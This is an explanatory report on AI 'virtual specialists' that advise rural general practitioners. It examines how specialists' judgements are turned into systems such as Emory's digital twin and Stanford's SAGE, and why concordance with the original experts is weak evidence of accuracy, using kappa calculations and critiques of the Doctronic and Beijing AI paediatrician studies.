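# Relying on a "virtual specialist" AI in general practice: expert validation, failure modes and accountability

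## What a virtual specialist is and why rural practices want one

A virtual specialist is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises a general practitioner (GP, or primary care physician in the United States) on questions the GP would otherwise take to a specialist such as a cardiologist, rheumatologist or paediatrician. Developers build it from the judgements of human specialists. The GP reads the advice, decides what to do and remains the patient's doctor. The idea is new and takes several forms. Goizueta Business School's *Training Innovative AI to Provide Expert Guidance on Prescription Medications* describes work at Emory University on a "decision-making digital twin" of a single physician, motivated partly by the lack of an expert second opinion at many clinics. A 2026 trial record on Tundra Space describes Stanford University's SAGE, which writes recommendations that doctors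 review before they decide. The case for such systems is strongest in rural practice, where a GP may have nobody to ask.

### How a GP gets specialist advice today

Patients usually reach a specialist through a referral. The GP writes to a clinic, the patient waits for an appointment and travels to it, and the specialist examines the patient and writes back with a diagnosis or a plan. The wait can be long even where the hospital is close. Peeters, Muris and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service*, followed 2,183 written requests for advice from GPs to one hospital in the south of the Netherlands. The patients who went on to a clinic got there after a median of 31 days. A telephone call is quicker when it works, but it often comes at a bad moment or fails to reach the specialist best placed to answer, and whoever picks up may not have the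 patient's full record.

In an eConsult, a GP sends a written question and a specialist answers it from the record without seeing the patient. *Examining Differences in Utilization of the Ontario eConsult Service* (Liddy, Guglani and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Ontario. The GP logs in to a secure website, types the question, attaches photographs or test results and picks one of 137 specialties. A case assigner passes the question to an available specialist, who has a week to send advice, recommend a referral or ask for more information. The two can keep writing to each other until the GP closes the case. In 2021 the median first reply came after one day, took the specialist 15 minutes and cost $50, and these medians were the same for rural and urban practices. Other services work differently. Stanford Medicine's *eConsult Program* gives its specialists three business days,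 and the Dutch GPs could not ask a follow-up question.

GPs mostly ask practical questions. In the Dutch sample, 21.6% of questions were about whether the patient needed to come to the clinic, 18.1% about drug treatment, 17.8% about which tests to order and only 15.3% about the diagnosis. A system that diagnosed every disease correctly would still leave most of these questions unanswered.

The answers lead GPs to drop some referrals and make others they had not planned. Among rural eConsults in Ontario, GPs reported dropping a referral they had been considering in 48% of cases and making an unplanned one in 3%. Those figures come from a survey that GPs fill in when they close a case. Peeters and colleagues instead checked hospital records for the following six months, and found that 36.8% of eConsults avoided a referral while 11.9% led to one the GP had not intended. These additional referrals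 deserve as much attention as the avoided ones, because they involve patients whose GP had underestimated the problem, and judging a virtual specialist only by the journeys it saves would overlook them. Both studies counted referrals and neither measured patients' health, so it remains unknown whether the patients who avoided a trip were right to stay at home.

eConsults have known weaknesses. *Provision of Digital Primary Health Care Services*, an overview of published reviews, lists GPs who leave out information the specialist needs, specialists who give unclear directions, and the lack of any specialist follow-up afterwards. A virtual specialist does not escape the first of these, because it too works from whatever the GP, or the record, supplies.

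### Where no specialist is within reach

HealthDay's *Nonmetropolitan areas have fewer health care workers* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of US national survey data for 2019 to 2023, nonmetropolitan areas had 44.4% fewer health workers per 10,000 residents than metropolitan areas. The gap was widest in occupations that need long training. The rate for physicians was 0.31 times the metropolitan rate, and the rate for surgeons was 0.35 times.

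Some areas have no specialists at all in a given field. Rheumatologists treat joint diseases and disorders in which the immune system attacks the body. MDedge's *Rheumatology Workforce May Have Grown, But It’s Still Not Enough* reports that 93% of rural counties have no rheumatologist for adults, compared with 48% of urban counties. Eight states have no paediatric rheumatologist, according to The Rheumatologist. Even cardiologists are absent from 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties, according to a 2024 journal count cited by Atman Health (2026), a company that is building an AI system for heart patients and uses the figure to support its case.

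County counts somewhat overstate the isolation, since a county with no specialist may lie next to one with several. Distances are a better guide, though the evidence is older. Healio (2013) reported a survey of small-town areas in which 16% were more than 75 miles from the nearest practising rheumatologist and some were more than 200 miles away. Most were therefore within a tolerable drive. Emory University's *Improving Rural Health Outcomes with AI* reports that many patients in rural Georgia still drive two hours or more to see a specialist. Supply is also unlikely to catch up soon. RheumNow's *ACR urges Alaska and Montana strengthen rheumatology care* cites a projection that American demand for rheumatology will exceed supply by more than 4,700 physicians by 2030.

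People in rural counties are also more likely than city dwellers to die early from heart disease, cancer, stroke, chronic lung disease and accidents. NPR's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026) cites this finding from a 2024 report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which judged many of the deaths preventable with timely, good care. The agency blamed poverty, poor insurance and sparse emergency services as well as distance and the shortage of doctors, and better advice to the GP would help with only some of these problems.

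eConsults already carry a specialist's opinion to any practice with an internet connection. A practice might still want an AI because specialists are scarce and every eConsult reply takes up a specialist's time. Stanford Bio-X's *Interdisciplinary Initiatives Program Round 12* (2024) reports that over 25 million Americans have deficient access to specialist expertise, and identifies specialist labour as the constraint on eConsults. In Stanford Department of Medicine's *New Frontiers in Team Science*, Olivia Jee, who directs Stanford's eConsult programme, says that GPs also spend time framing a tight, well-supported question, and she hopes AI can help both the GP and the specialist. Software can also reply while the patient is still in the room.

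eConsults and virtual specialists both reach the patient through a GP, so neither can help people who don't have one. Liddy and colleagues note that at least 376,000 rural residents of Ontario had no access to primary care in 2022. About 17% of Ontarians live in rural areas, but rural practices sent only 10% of the eConsults.

The United States has set up a $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program, and some states plan to spend part of their share on AI tools that suggest diagnoses and treatments to clinicians, according to a review of their plans in KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. The same article cites a count of only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural healthcare between 2010 and April 2025, few of which examined implementation or outcomes. The federal agency that runs the fund has no reporting requirements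 specific to AI. A rural practice may therefore be offered a subsidised system before anyone has shown that it helps practices of that kind.

### Systems that advise and systems that treat

Many of the newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Developers often add retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents, such as treatment guidelines or the patient's record, and gives the relevant passages to the model before it answers. The Stanford Bio-X project combines a language model with medical records and reference sources in this way to predict the tests and drugs a specialist would order. The GP can check the answer against the retrieved passages, though the model can still misinterpret a passage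 or receive the wrong one. Some developers don't use the language model for clinical decisions at all. Atman Health uses one to read records and talk to patients, while a separate program that follows explicit rules chooses the drug and dose.

An AI agent is software that goes beyond answering questions to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. For instance, it might question a patient, check a laboratory result and change an appointment. An agent can also help a clinician rather than treat patients itself. Michigan Today's *The AI agent will see you now* describes one under development for a mobile clinic, where it would watch a family doctor or nurse practitioner and talk them through procedures they have not trained in.

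Who acts on the output matters most to a practice. A virtual specialist advises the GP, who has met the patient and can set the advice aside. GPs often do this with human specialists' advice too. In the Dutch study, they followed a recommendation to refer in only 56.9% of cases. Other systems, by contrast, are meant to treat patients directly. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* sets out a programme in which the American research agency is funding agents that would adjust heart patients' medication on their own, supervised by a second AI. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* describes the aim as changing care plans without a human cardiologist's oversight.

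Some arrangements fall between these two. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* reports that a Massachusetts hospital chain has an AI agent question patients by chat and then send a doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) proposes "triadic care", in which Google DeepMind's agents would deal with patients under a physician's authority.

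Some common objections to rural AI apply fully only to systems that treat patients directly. Carrie Henning-Smith, a rural health researcher at the University of Minnesota, told NPR that a patient whose first and only provider is an avatar loses trust, comfort and continuity. Those losses are less of a concern when a GP consults the AI, because the patient still sees their own GP. Australia's college for rural doctors, ACRRM, takes a similar position in *Making AI Relevant for Rural Generalists*, accepting AI that helps rural doctors do their jobs under clinicians' oversight but rejecting AI that replaces them. However, the GP is a safeguard only if they can recognise bad advice in a field where they sought help.

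### The decision, and an invented practice

In an invented example, two doctors run a rural practice three hours by road from the nearest rheumatologist. They have been offered a virtual rheumatologist and expect to ask it 10 questions a week, or 520 a year. One of the questions is "does this patient have lupus?" Lupus is a long-term disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, most often the skin, joints, kidneys and blood. Its signs come and go and resemble those of more common illnesses, and no single test settles the diagnosis, so the doctor has to weigh symptoms, examination and blood results together.

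A false alarm sends the patient on a six-hour round trip and may lead to drugs they do not need, while a missed case can let kidney damage progress unnoticed. The Rheumatologist reported that the American College of Rheumatology considered the problem serious enough to run teaching sessions on lupus for doctors outside the specialty, which it has done since 2016.

The figure of 520 questions is high compared with human eConsults. The average rural clinician in Ontario sent about 13 in 2021 across all specialties, and all 574 rural clinicians together sent rheumatologists only 235. But people ask fewer questions when each one takes up a colleague's time, and they would probably ask more of software that answers at once. The system is attractive because human rheumatologists, at Ontario's median time and price, would need 130 hours a year to answer the invented practice's questions, at a cost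 of $26,000. At that volume, however, an error in one answer out of a hundred would affect about five patients a year.

One of the two doctors is the clinical lead, who is responsible within the practice for the safety of its care. The lead must decide whether the practice may rely on the system, for which questions and with what safeguards. For example, the lead might accept the system's advice on which blood tests to order but require a human rheumatologist's eConsult before anyone rules out lupus.

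The lead first establishes whose judgements went into the system and how, then asks what those specialists' approval of it proves. The lead then tests it on patients the specialists did not foresee, counts how often its advice would do harm, including by leaving something out, and finds out how doctors behave once they have the advice. The next check is whether a practice three hours from a hospital can carry the advice out. The practice then runs the system on real patients with its answers hidden from the treating doctor, and keeps monitoring it after it goes live. Finally, the lead reads what the regulator has examined and what it has left to the practice, and settles who is accountable if a patient comes to harm.

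## How specialists' judgements are turned into a system

A developer can capture a specialist's judgement by asking the specialist to decide invented cases, by asking them to write down what a colleague ought to ask, or by collecting what they wrote about real patients. All three methods have trouble capturing tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it in full. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* gives the example of doctors who treat aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) by threading a catheter into the brain. They can list the steps, but they cannot fully explain how they choose a coil or position the catheter. Such knowledge comes from repeated experience and works largely as intuition, according to the review *Appealing to Tacit Knowledge and Axiology to Enhance Medical Practice*.

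### Fitting a model to one expert's answers

Emory University's decision-making digital twin copies one decision by Caroline Collins, a primary care physician at Emory with a special interest in lifestyle medicine: whether to prescribe a GLP-1 drug. These drugs, such as Ozempic, lower blood sugar and help people lose weight. Karl Kuhnert, a professor at Emory's business school, is building the twin with the Tacit Object Modeler (TOM), software from the South African company Merlynn Intelligence Technologies.

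Kuhnert first asks the expert what she considers when making the decision. Goizueta Business School's *Expert Insight* article on the project reports that experts usually rely on seven to twelve variables, but according to TechTarget's *Supporting GLP-1 prescribing with digital twin technology*, Collins named 20 in an interview of about an hour and a half. The researchers then work out how to measure each variable, and the software generates 150 to 200 invented patients who differ on them. Collins decides each case, which takes several hours spread over a few days, and TOM fits a model to her answers. Kuhnert's team accepts the twin once it reproduces her decisions with accuracy in the "high 90s to 100 percent". Financial Advisor's *Digitizing Expertise*, written by promoters of the software, puts the whole process at less than two weeks.

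It matters a lot whether the expert names 7 variables or 20. Seven yes-or-no variables can combine in 128 ways, so 200 invented patients could cover every combination. Twenty can combine in more than a million ways, and 200 patients would cover about one in 5,000. The model has to infer what Collins would decide for the rest. This is easy if each variable pushes her towards or away from prescribing by a fixed amount, because there are only 20 weights to estimate. It is much harder if the effect of one variable depends on another, because 20 variables form 190 pairs, almost as many as the 200 answers the model learns from. Collins expects some of this difficulty and says that "certain combinations are going to be challenging".

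Neither article reports the score Collins's twin achieved, the kind of model TOM fits, or whether the accuracy check uses new patients. The last omission matters because a flexible enough model can reproduce every answer it was fitted to and still do badly on new patients.

The invented cases capture some tacit knowledge. Collins does not have to explain how she weighs one consideration against another, because the model infers it from her decisions. But the variables come from the earlier interview, so they include only those she can name. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* warns that experts may not remember exactly how they do a task they perform automatically, so a cue that Collins uses without noticing may be missing from the list.

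The specialist's digital twin also leaves out her reasoning. *AI Expert Twin* (2026) criticises digital twins in general for tracking a person's state and performance without modelling the thinking behind an expert's decision. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) proposes modelling how experts interpret a situation as well as what they decide, but it does not yet have a standard procedure for extracting those interpretations from interviews or records.

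Collins deliberately left race and socioeconomic status out of the twin, on the grounds that they do not directly affect how a patient responds to the drug. She included sex because a possible pregnancy affects the prescription. She thinks a patient's circumstances belong in the conversation between doctor and patient, so the GP has to remember to raise them.

Kuhnert and Collins describe the twin as a second opinion. A doctor would consult it on a phone, would know whose judgement it copied, and would still have to notice anything it failed to consider. Collins says that using it in place of a clinician "could get patients into trouble". She says it could help rural doctors and small hospitals, and gives the example of a GP with no rheumatologist in reach who asks a twin, "Does this patient have lupus?" The example is hypothetical, and Emory has not reported building a lupus twin.

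Lupus would be a harder test of the method than GLP-1 prescribing. Good doctors disagree about when to prescribe GLP-1 drugs, and Collins notes that a surgeon who operates for obesity might decide differently from her. A faithful copy of her view is therefore useful in itself, provided the GP knows whose view it is. But whether a patient has lupus is a matter of fact, and the rheumatologist whose judgement is copied can be wrong about it.

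The twin would also apply a specialist's weights to findings from a GP's examination. A rheumatologist deciding an invented case reads "swollen joints: yes" on a screen. In the rural practice, the GP has to decide whether the joints are swollen or merely painful, and telling them apart is part of the skill for which GPs consult rheumatologists.

A twin also answers only the one question its expert answered, and the invented practice's 520 questions a year would cover dozens of different decisions. Kuhnert imagines a library of twins for critical decisions made in Emory's hospitals. Collins suggests that insurers could also consult her twin before agreeing to pay for the drug. It would then no longer be a second opinion, because the GP could not overrule it.

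Searches of PubMed and the wider web found no peer-reviewed test of the Emory twin. Commercial claims for the software go well beyond the published evidence. *AI and Me* (Tynan, 2025), a set of slides from a British company that installs TOM, lists Ozempic approval and cancer drug approval among the expert decisions that organisations have "successfully replicated", but includes no test results.

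### The model of the judge

The twin has an ancestor in the psychology of the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers fitted simple equations to the judgements of experts. They called the result a model of the judge. The usual form was linear:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the facts of a case, such as test scores, and ŷ is the model's estimate of the judge's rating. The researcher chooses the weights, b₀ to bₖ, that bring ŷ as close as possible to the ratings the judge gave, without using the true answers.

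Models fitted to specialists' judgements could be more accurate than the specialists themselves. Lewis Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models fitted to those same psychologists averaged 0.31. Robyn Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, found a similar gain at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of them as students, while the ratings from a model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25.

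The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same test profile on two different days may rate it differently, because of tiredness or the memory of a recent patient, while the equation gives the same answer both times. The gain can be written down exactly. Let R be the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's, and let r(model) and r(judge) be their correlations with the truth. The model fails to reproduce some part of the judge's ratings, and r(rest) is the correlation of that leftover part with the truth. Then:

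r(judge) = R × r(model) + √(1 − R²) × r(rest)

If the leftover part is pure inconsistency, r(rest) is zero and the judge does worse than the model. For example, with R at 0.8 and r(model) at 0.5, the judge scores 0.40. But the leftover part may contain real knowledge that the equation cannot express. If r(rest) is 0.2 instead, the judge scores 0.52 and does better than the model.

Whether a virtual specialist improves on its expert therefore depends on whether the copying discards noise or knowledge. Goldberg's psychologists worked only from the test scores used in the equation, so they had little opportunity to draw on other information. Collins is in the same position when she assesses invented patients on a screen. A rheumatologist seeing a patient in person can look at the rash, hear how the pain began and ask another question, and a model fitted to 20 variables loses all of that. The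 finding that the model can beat the judge is good evidence about judgements made from a form, but much weaker evidence about consultations.

Emory's acceptance rule also limits any such gain. If two deciders agree on 97% of a set of yes-or-no cases, their accuracy on that set can differ by at most three percentage points. If Collins were right 85% of the time, a twin that passed at 97% would be right between 82% and 88% of the time. A twin that meets the rule can therefore give many more doctors access to her judgement, but it cannot be much more accurate than she is.

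Copying a specialist's judgements does not remove systematic error. A rheumatologist might habitually give too little weight to protein in the urine, an early sign that lupus is damaging the kidneys. Her random slips would roughly cancel out over 200 cases, but this habit would push her judgements in the same direction every time, so a model fitted to them would also give protein too little weight. In Goldberg's data, an equation with weights fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Copying the psychologists had closed only about a sixth of the gap between 0.28 and 0.46, and most of the remainder came from the psychologists' incorrect weights.

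In Emory Business' *How AI could digitize human expertise* (2018), Merlynn's managing director, Carl Wocke, presents "getting the bias of an expert" as a benefit to customers facing hard decisions. He has a point, because a GP with nobody to ask has biases too, and probably larger ones outside their own field. The promoters writing in Financial Advisor concede that experts are sometimes wrong, and argue only that other people would do better by deciding as the expert does. That is plausible for a rural practice, although nobody has measured it there. But copying a rheumatologist's judgement also copies her blind spots, which then affect patients at every practice that installs the twin, not only her own.

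One remedy is to ask more than one expert. *Developing DELPHI expert consensus rules for a digital twin model* did this for the intensive care of stroke patients. In the Delphi method, a panel votes on a list of statements over several rounds until its members agree or stop changing their votes. After three rounds, the panel had agreed on 93 of 120 statements, including all of those about the main direction of care. A panel removes one person's quirks, but not the errors that a whole specialty shares. It also leaves the other 27 statements unsettled, and a GP may well need help with exactly those questions. Dhar and Pople (1987) described how, in an earlier generation of medical and business software, rules drawn from experience often contained unstated assumptions and broke down in cases where those assumptions did not hold.

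*A digital twin model for evidence-based clinical decision support*, which concerns the treatment of a bone marrow cancer, argues that a single doctor's pattern recognition works well for common decisions but is largely useless for rare ones. For those, it proposes looking up what other doctors have published about similar patients.

### Joining specialists' templates to a language model

Looking things up is also central to Stanford's SAGE (Specialist AI Guiding Experts), which grew out of the university's eConsult service. The service's specialists had already written templates for the questions that GPs send most often. Each template lists what the GP must include and what would be useful to add, such as key history, current drugs, blood results and other illnesses. For *Asking the Right Questions*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 173 of these templates and studied 145, which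 covered 20 specialties including rheumatology.

A template records which facts a specialist wants before answering, but not what the specialist would do with them. In SAGE, that reasoning comes mostly from a language model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a language model with predictive models and vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that software can find similar texts. These components send the question to the right specialty, retrieve relevant parts of the patient's record, suggest recommendations with supporting evidence and draft a reply.

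The version of SAGE that Wu and colleagues compared with human specialists on 40 eConsults was simpler than this description suggests. Its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received the GP's question, the patient's three most recent long notes, prioritising those from the relevant specialty, and the 20 most recent laboratory values. It then wrote an assessment, recommendations with reasons, a contingency plan and citations. McCoy and colleagues describe filling in the templates automatically from the record as work still under way. Stanford's specialists shaped the questions, but the medical advice came largely from a general-purpose model, so a clinical lead who hears that specialists built a system should ask which part they built.

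Selecting recent material saves space but can leave out important information. With lupus, a rash noted four summers ago might be the missing evidence for a diagnosis, while the 20 latest laboratory values might all come from one week in hospital. The system also works from text. One physician who compared the replies noticed that the human specialists sometimes looked at the heart tracing itself or considered the patient's insurance, which the AI could not do.

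Mistakes in the patient's record carry over into the specialist's advice. Stanford Department of Medicine describes a typical case in which a GP's note misstates one symptom and its timing, and a human neurologist who answers by eConsult orders unhelpful tests. Months later the patient meets the neurologist, corrects the note, and gets a diagnosis. The AI would have worked from the same faulty note.

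McCoy and colleagues also tested how much of the specialists' contribution a language model could supply on its own. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the name of a specialty and a condition, and had each write the template. OpenAI's o3 did best, covering 92.2% of the items in the specialists' versions, but its templates were 2.58 times as long. When the researchers cut each template to the specialists' length, keeping the items that a second AI step ranked as most important, coverage fell to 60.4%. For the six models' full-length templates, coverage was 97.4% in kidney medicine but 61.5% in psychiatry, where more depends on the patient's story than on laboratory results.

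Models can also identify items that specialists consider necessary. Specialists who reviewed a separate set of AI-written templates, on new topics, judged 18 items per template necessary, whereas Stanford's own templates average eight. Stanford's templates were written under instructions to keep the burden on GPs low, so their brevity reflects a decision about how much to ask of a busy doctor as well as medical knowledge. Software that reads the record itself might not need such short templates.

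A template is useful in a rural practice because a GP can read it, see what the specialist considers relevant and notice what is missing. Specialists can also change one item without rebuilding the rest. However, McCoy and colleagues report that a template library needs constant updating and that fixed templates do not capture unusual cases. They add that a few Stanford specialists wrote their templates, which may therefore reflect personal habits and may not suit other health systems.

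Stanford has registered a study of whether SAGE helps doctors make decisions, and Tundra Space's *Testing an AI Tool to Help Primary Care Clinicians* reproduces the registry entry. Fifteen physicians will decide made-up cases, both with SAGE and with a standard eConsult format, and the researchers will assess whether the decisions are sound, timely and in line with what a specialist would advise. This is a better test than comparing the software's text with a specialist's, because it looks at what the doctor does. The study had not begun recruiting on 16 July 2026, although the entry gave September 2026 as its completion date, and no results were found. A study with fifteen doctors and invented patients can reveal confusing output and common mistakes, but it is unlikely to reveal a dangerous error that occurs once in several hundred cases.

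### Training on specialists' records

Training, unlike retrieval, changes the language model itself. A developer collects many questions with specialists' replies, then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its replies resemble the specialists'. The developers of an AI paediatrician in Beijing trained it this way, using specialists' experience and records.

An eConsult service produces suitable material as a by-product. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) drew on 4,356 pairs of GP questions and specialist answers from Stanford in 2023 and 2024. It used them to build a safety test and trained no model on them, but they show what a training set might look like. Unlike Collins's invented patients, the patients in these records are real and have untidy problems, and many specialists answered the questions. A model trained on such records could learn patterns that no specialist has put into words,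 including how specialists handle combinations that nobody would have thought to construct. This is the most promising of the three approaches for capturing tacit knowledge.

The same records also contain the specialists' mistakes. Specialist reviewers judged whether the recommendations in each case were appropriate and complete before it could enter the NOHARM test, which kept only ten cases per specialty. Nobody is likely to review thousands of training examples with the same care. Training on many specialists averages out individual inconsistency, much as the model of the judge does, but it doesn't remove errors that most of them make. If Stanford's specialists routinely leave a useful test out of their replies, the trained model will tend to leave it out too.

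Developers can also train on what specialists did. The Stanford Bio-X project, which aims to predict a specialist's orders, plans to score its predictions against the actual orders. Orders are plentiful and easy to count. But a specialist often places them after seeing the patient, because of a finding that was not in the GP's note, so the model lacks the information that prompted the decision. A decision to watch and wait may leave no order.

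The Stanford system would add an explanatory note to each list of orders. The note can help a GP spot an error, but the language model writes it, so it isn't a record of the specialist's own reasoning. Developers can instead ask specialists to write out their thinking on each case and train on that, but as in Kuhnert's interview, specialists can give only the reasoning they are able to put into words.

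Some products copy a clinician's manner as well. R&D World reports on an AI twin of one clinician, trained on authorised recordings, publications and interviews. It reproduces his vocabulary and rhythm of speech along with his views. A familiar voice may make the advice more persuasive without making it more accurate.

Training a model on specialists' replies makes it hardest to find out whose judgement a GP is relying on. Emory's twin carries one doctor's name, and a practice could in principle ask the people who wrote Stanford's templates. A trained model blends thousands of replies, so neither the GP nor the developer can usually trace a piece of advice to a particular specialist.

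A model trained on past replies is also harder to update. It may keep giving the old advice until its developer retrains it or supplies the new guidance by retrieval. Stanford, by contrast, can rewrite a template. Kuhnert told TechTarget that a twin can change whenever new findings come in, and Collins could decide a fresh set of cases in a few hours if asked.

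## What agreement with the original experts shows

Developers usually test a finished system by comparing its answers with those of the specialists who helped build it, because these specialists are available and the test can be done without waiting months to learn patients' outcomes. The result, called concordance, is the share of cases in which the system and an expert give the same answer.

Agreement with the original expert measures fidelity, or how closely the system copies her. It is evidence of the system's correctness only to the extent that she is correct herself. If the system repeats one of her habitual mistakes, the test counts it as a success. Asking her to review the system's advice will not reveal the mistake, because it will look right to her. Finding it requires a reference standard (the answers a test treats as correct) from another source.

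### What a high percentage can hide

As with Emory's twin, a system that agrees with its expert in 97% of yes-or-no cases can be at most three percentage points more or less accurate than the expert. If a rheumatologist is right in 90 out of 100 cases, the system's accuracy lies between 87% and 93%, and the agreement rate can't narrow that range. A system that was right every time would agree with the rheumatologist in only 90 cases, so it would fail Emory's acceptance rule despite being more accurate.

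Percentages are even less informative when one answer is rare. Suppose the expert and the system each judge that a patient needs to see a rheumatologist urgently in 100 of 1,000 cases, and they give the same answer in 950.

| | System: yes | System: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: yes | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Expert: no | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Agreement of 95% looks reassuring, but a system that answered no for every patient would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

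κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept their usual proportions of yes and no. Both would answer yes in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases and no in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the system that always answered no would get, means agreement no better than chance.

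A kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement on the scale that Wu and colleagues use, yet the system missed 25 of the 100 patients whom the expert wanted to see urgently. If all 520 of the invented practice's yearly questions were of this kind, the system would miss 13 of the 52 urgent patients. Kappa also gives a missed patient and a needless journey the same weight, so a clinical lead should ask for the four counts in the middle of the table as well as any summary.

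### Forty eConsults and 500 urgent-care visits

Stanford's test of SAGE used real eConsults, with the specialists' replies as the reference. The AI's advice came from a general-purpose model, so its design did not guarantee agreement with them. Three blinded internal medicine physicians judged whether each AI reply agreed with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 of the 40 pairs did. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

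The AI can disagree with the specialist without being wrong. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a patient taking thyroid hormone had a blood test suggesting that the dose was too low. The specialist wanted to repeat the tests before changing the dose, while the AI advised increasing it immediately. Comparing the two replies doesn't show which would have been better for the patient, and Wu and colleagues warn against assuming that the specialists' replies represent the best care.

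The physicians also differed on which pairs agreed. All three gave the same verdict in 61.3% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.456, and kappa between any two physicians ranged from 0.34 to 0.59. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range for agreement between physicians, 0.69 to 0.90, but those figures compare each physician with the majority verdict, which includes that physician's own vote. On a panel of three, a physician who agrees with either colleague is always in the majority.

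The study's main purpose was to test whether a language model could take over the judging. The best model, DeepSeek R1, matched the majority verdict with a kappa of 0.75, or about 35 of the 40 cases. Its kappas with the individual physicians were between 0.55 and 0.65, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, or better. A developer could use such a judge to compare thousands of replies at little cost. However, it would still measure agreement with a specialist's short reply, which is an incomplete standard. Of the separate claims in the AI's replies, 48.9% concerned matters the specialist had not mentioned, and the comparison could not show whether these were useful additions or unnecessary tests.

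Reviewers' preferences are an even weaker guide. Of the concordant pairs each rated, one physician preferred the AI's reply in 81.8% and another in 12.5%.

Doctronic, an American company whose AI interviews patients by chat, has reported much higher agreement. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI with the clinicians who saw the same patients by video in 500 consecutive urgent-care visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. The system is meant to work independently as a doctor rather than advise a GP, but the methods behind these figures could inflate the results of any system, including one that advises GPs.

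The clinicians received the AI's notes before they met the patient, so their conclusions were not independent of the AI's. In one published example, the AI listed a viral infection first and the clinician diagnosed strep throat. The plan in the clinician's note begins "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", and the intake was apparently the AI's interview. The judge recorded the two plans as concordant.

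The judge that compared the AI's plans with the clinicians' was another language model. The AI's plans often covered several possible diagnoses, with a treatment for each if tests confirmed it, and a plan that broad is compatible with almost any plan a clinician might write. When the same model scored the overall similarity of the two notes, the average was only 6.1 out of 10.

One physician then reviewed 97 pairs in which the judge had found different diagnoses (the paper's count of 405 matches would leave 95). The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, found the same diagnosis in different words in 36, and could not decide in 17. The physician could tell from their style which notes were the AI's. No physician systematically reviewed the matching pairs, where any error that a clinician adopted from the AI would be.

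The review also found cases in which the AI disagreed with the clinician and was judged to have done better. A woman with pain in her side had just finished antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI suspected a kidney stone or a kidney infection and proposed urine tests, blood tests and a scan, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and waiting. The reviewer thought the AI's note was better, although it would fail a test of agreement with the clinician.

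Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". However, in its publicity piece *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* (2025), the company claims accuracy matching that of experienced physicians. It also says the evaluators did not know which notes came from the AI, whereas Hayat and colleagues report that blinding the physician proved impractical.

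### From one hospital's experts to other hospitals

Beijing Children's Hospital and two technology companies built an AI paediatrician for places with few children's specialists. *中国顶级儿童医院，要造100万个AI儿科医生* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报), reports that 300 of the hospital's specialists explained to engineers how they question patients and reach a diagnosis. The developers also trained the model on the hospital's records. The same hospital then tested the system for nearly a month and began using it on 13 February 2025.

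The AI's first patient was an eight-year-old boy with tics and an unexplained mass at the base of his skull. According to China Daily, 13 experts and the hospital's head, Ni Xin, concluded that he needed further MRI scans. The newspaper reported that engineers entered his records into the AI and that its recommendations "closely aligned" with the experts'. A later article in the same newspaper, Wang (2025), *Medical use of AI models revolutionizes diagnoses*, describes the AI's conclusion as nearly identical to the specialists' joint diagnosis. The later article therefore describes agreement on a diagnosis, while the earlier one reported agreement that the boy needed more scans.

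Xinhua's *AI pediatrician to enter more grassroots hospitals in China* reports that the AI's diagnoses matched the experts' decisions in 95% of "over 10" consultations. If each consultation counted once, there must have been at least 19, because no smaller number gives a rate that rounds to 95%. One disagreement in 19 would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. The consultations also used the Expert Version, designed for complex diseases, rather than the Basic Version, which is for doctors outside the big hospitals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beijing Children's Hospital Launches Grassroots Version of "AI Pediatrician"* that the two share an underlying model, but a test of one is at best indirect evidence about the other. Five weeks after the first clinical use, the hospital launched both versions, and the developer announced that they would go to more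 than 150 county hospitals in neighbouring Hebei Province.

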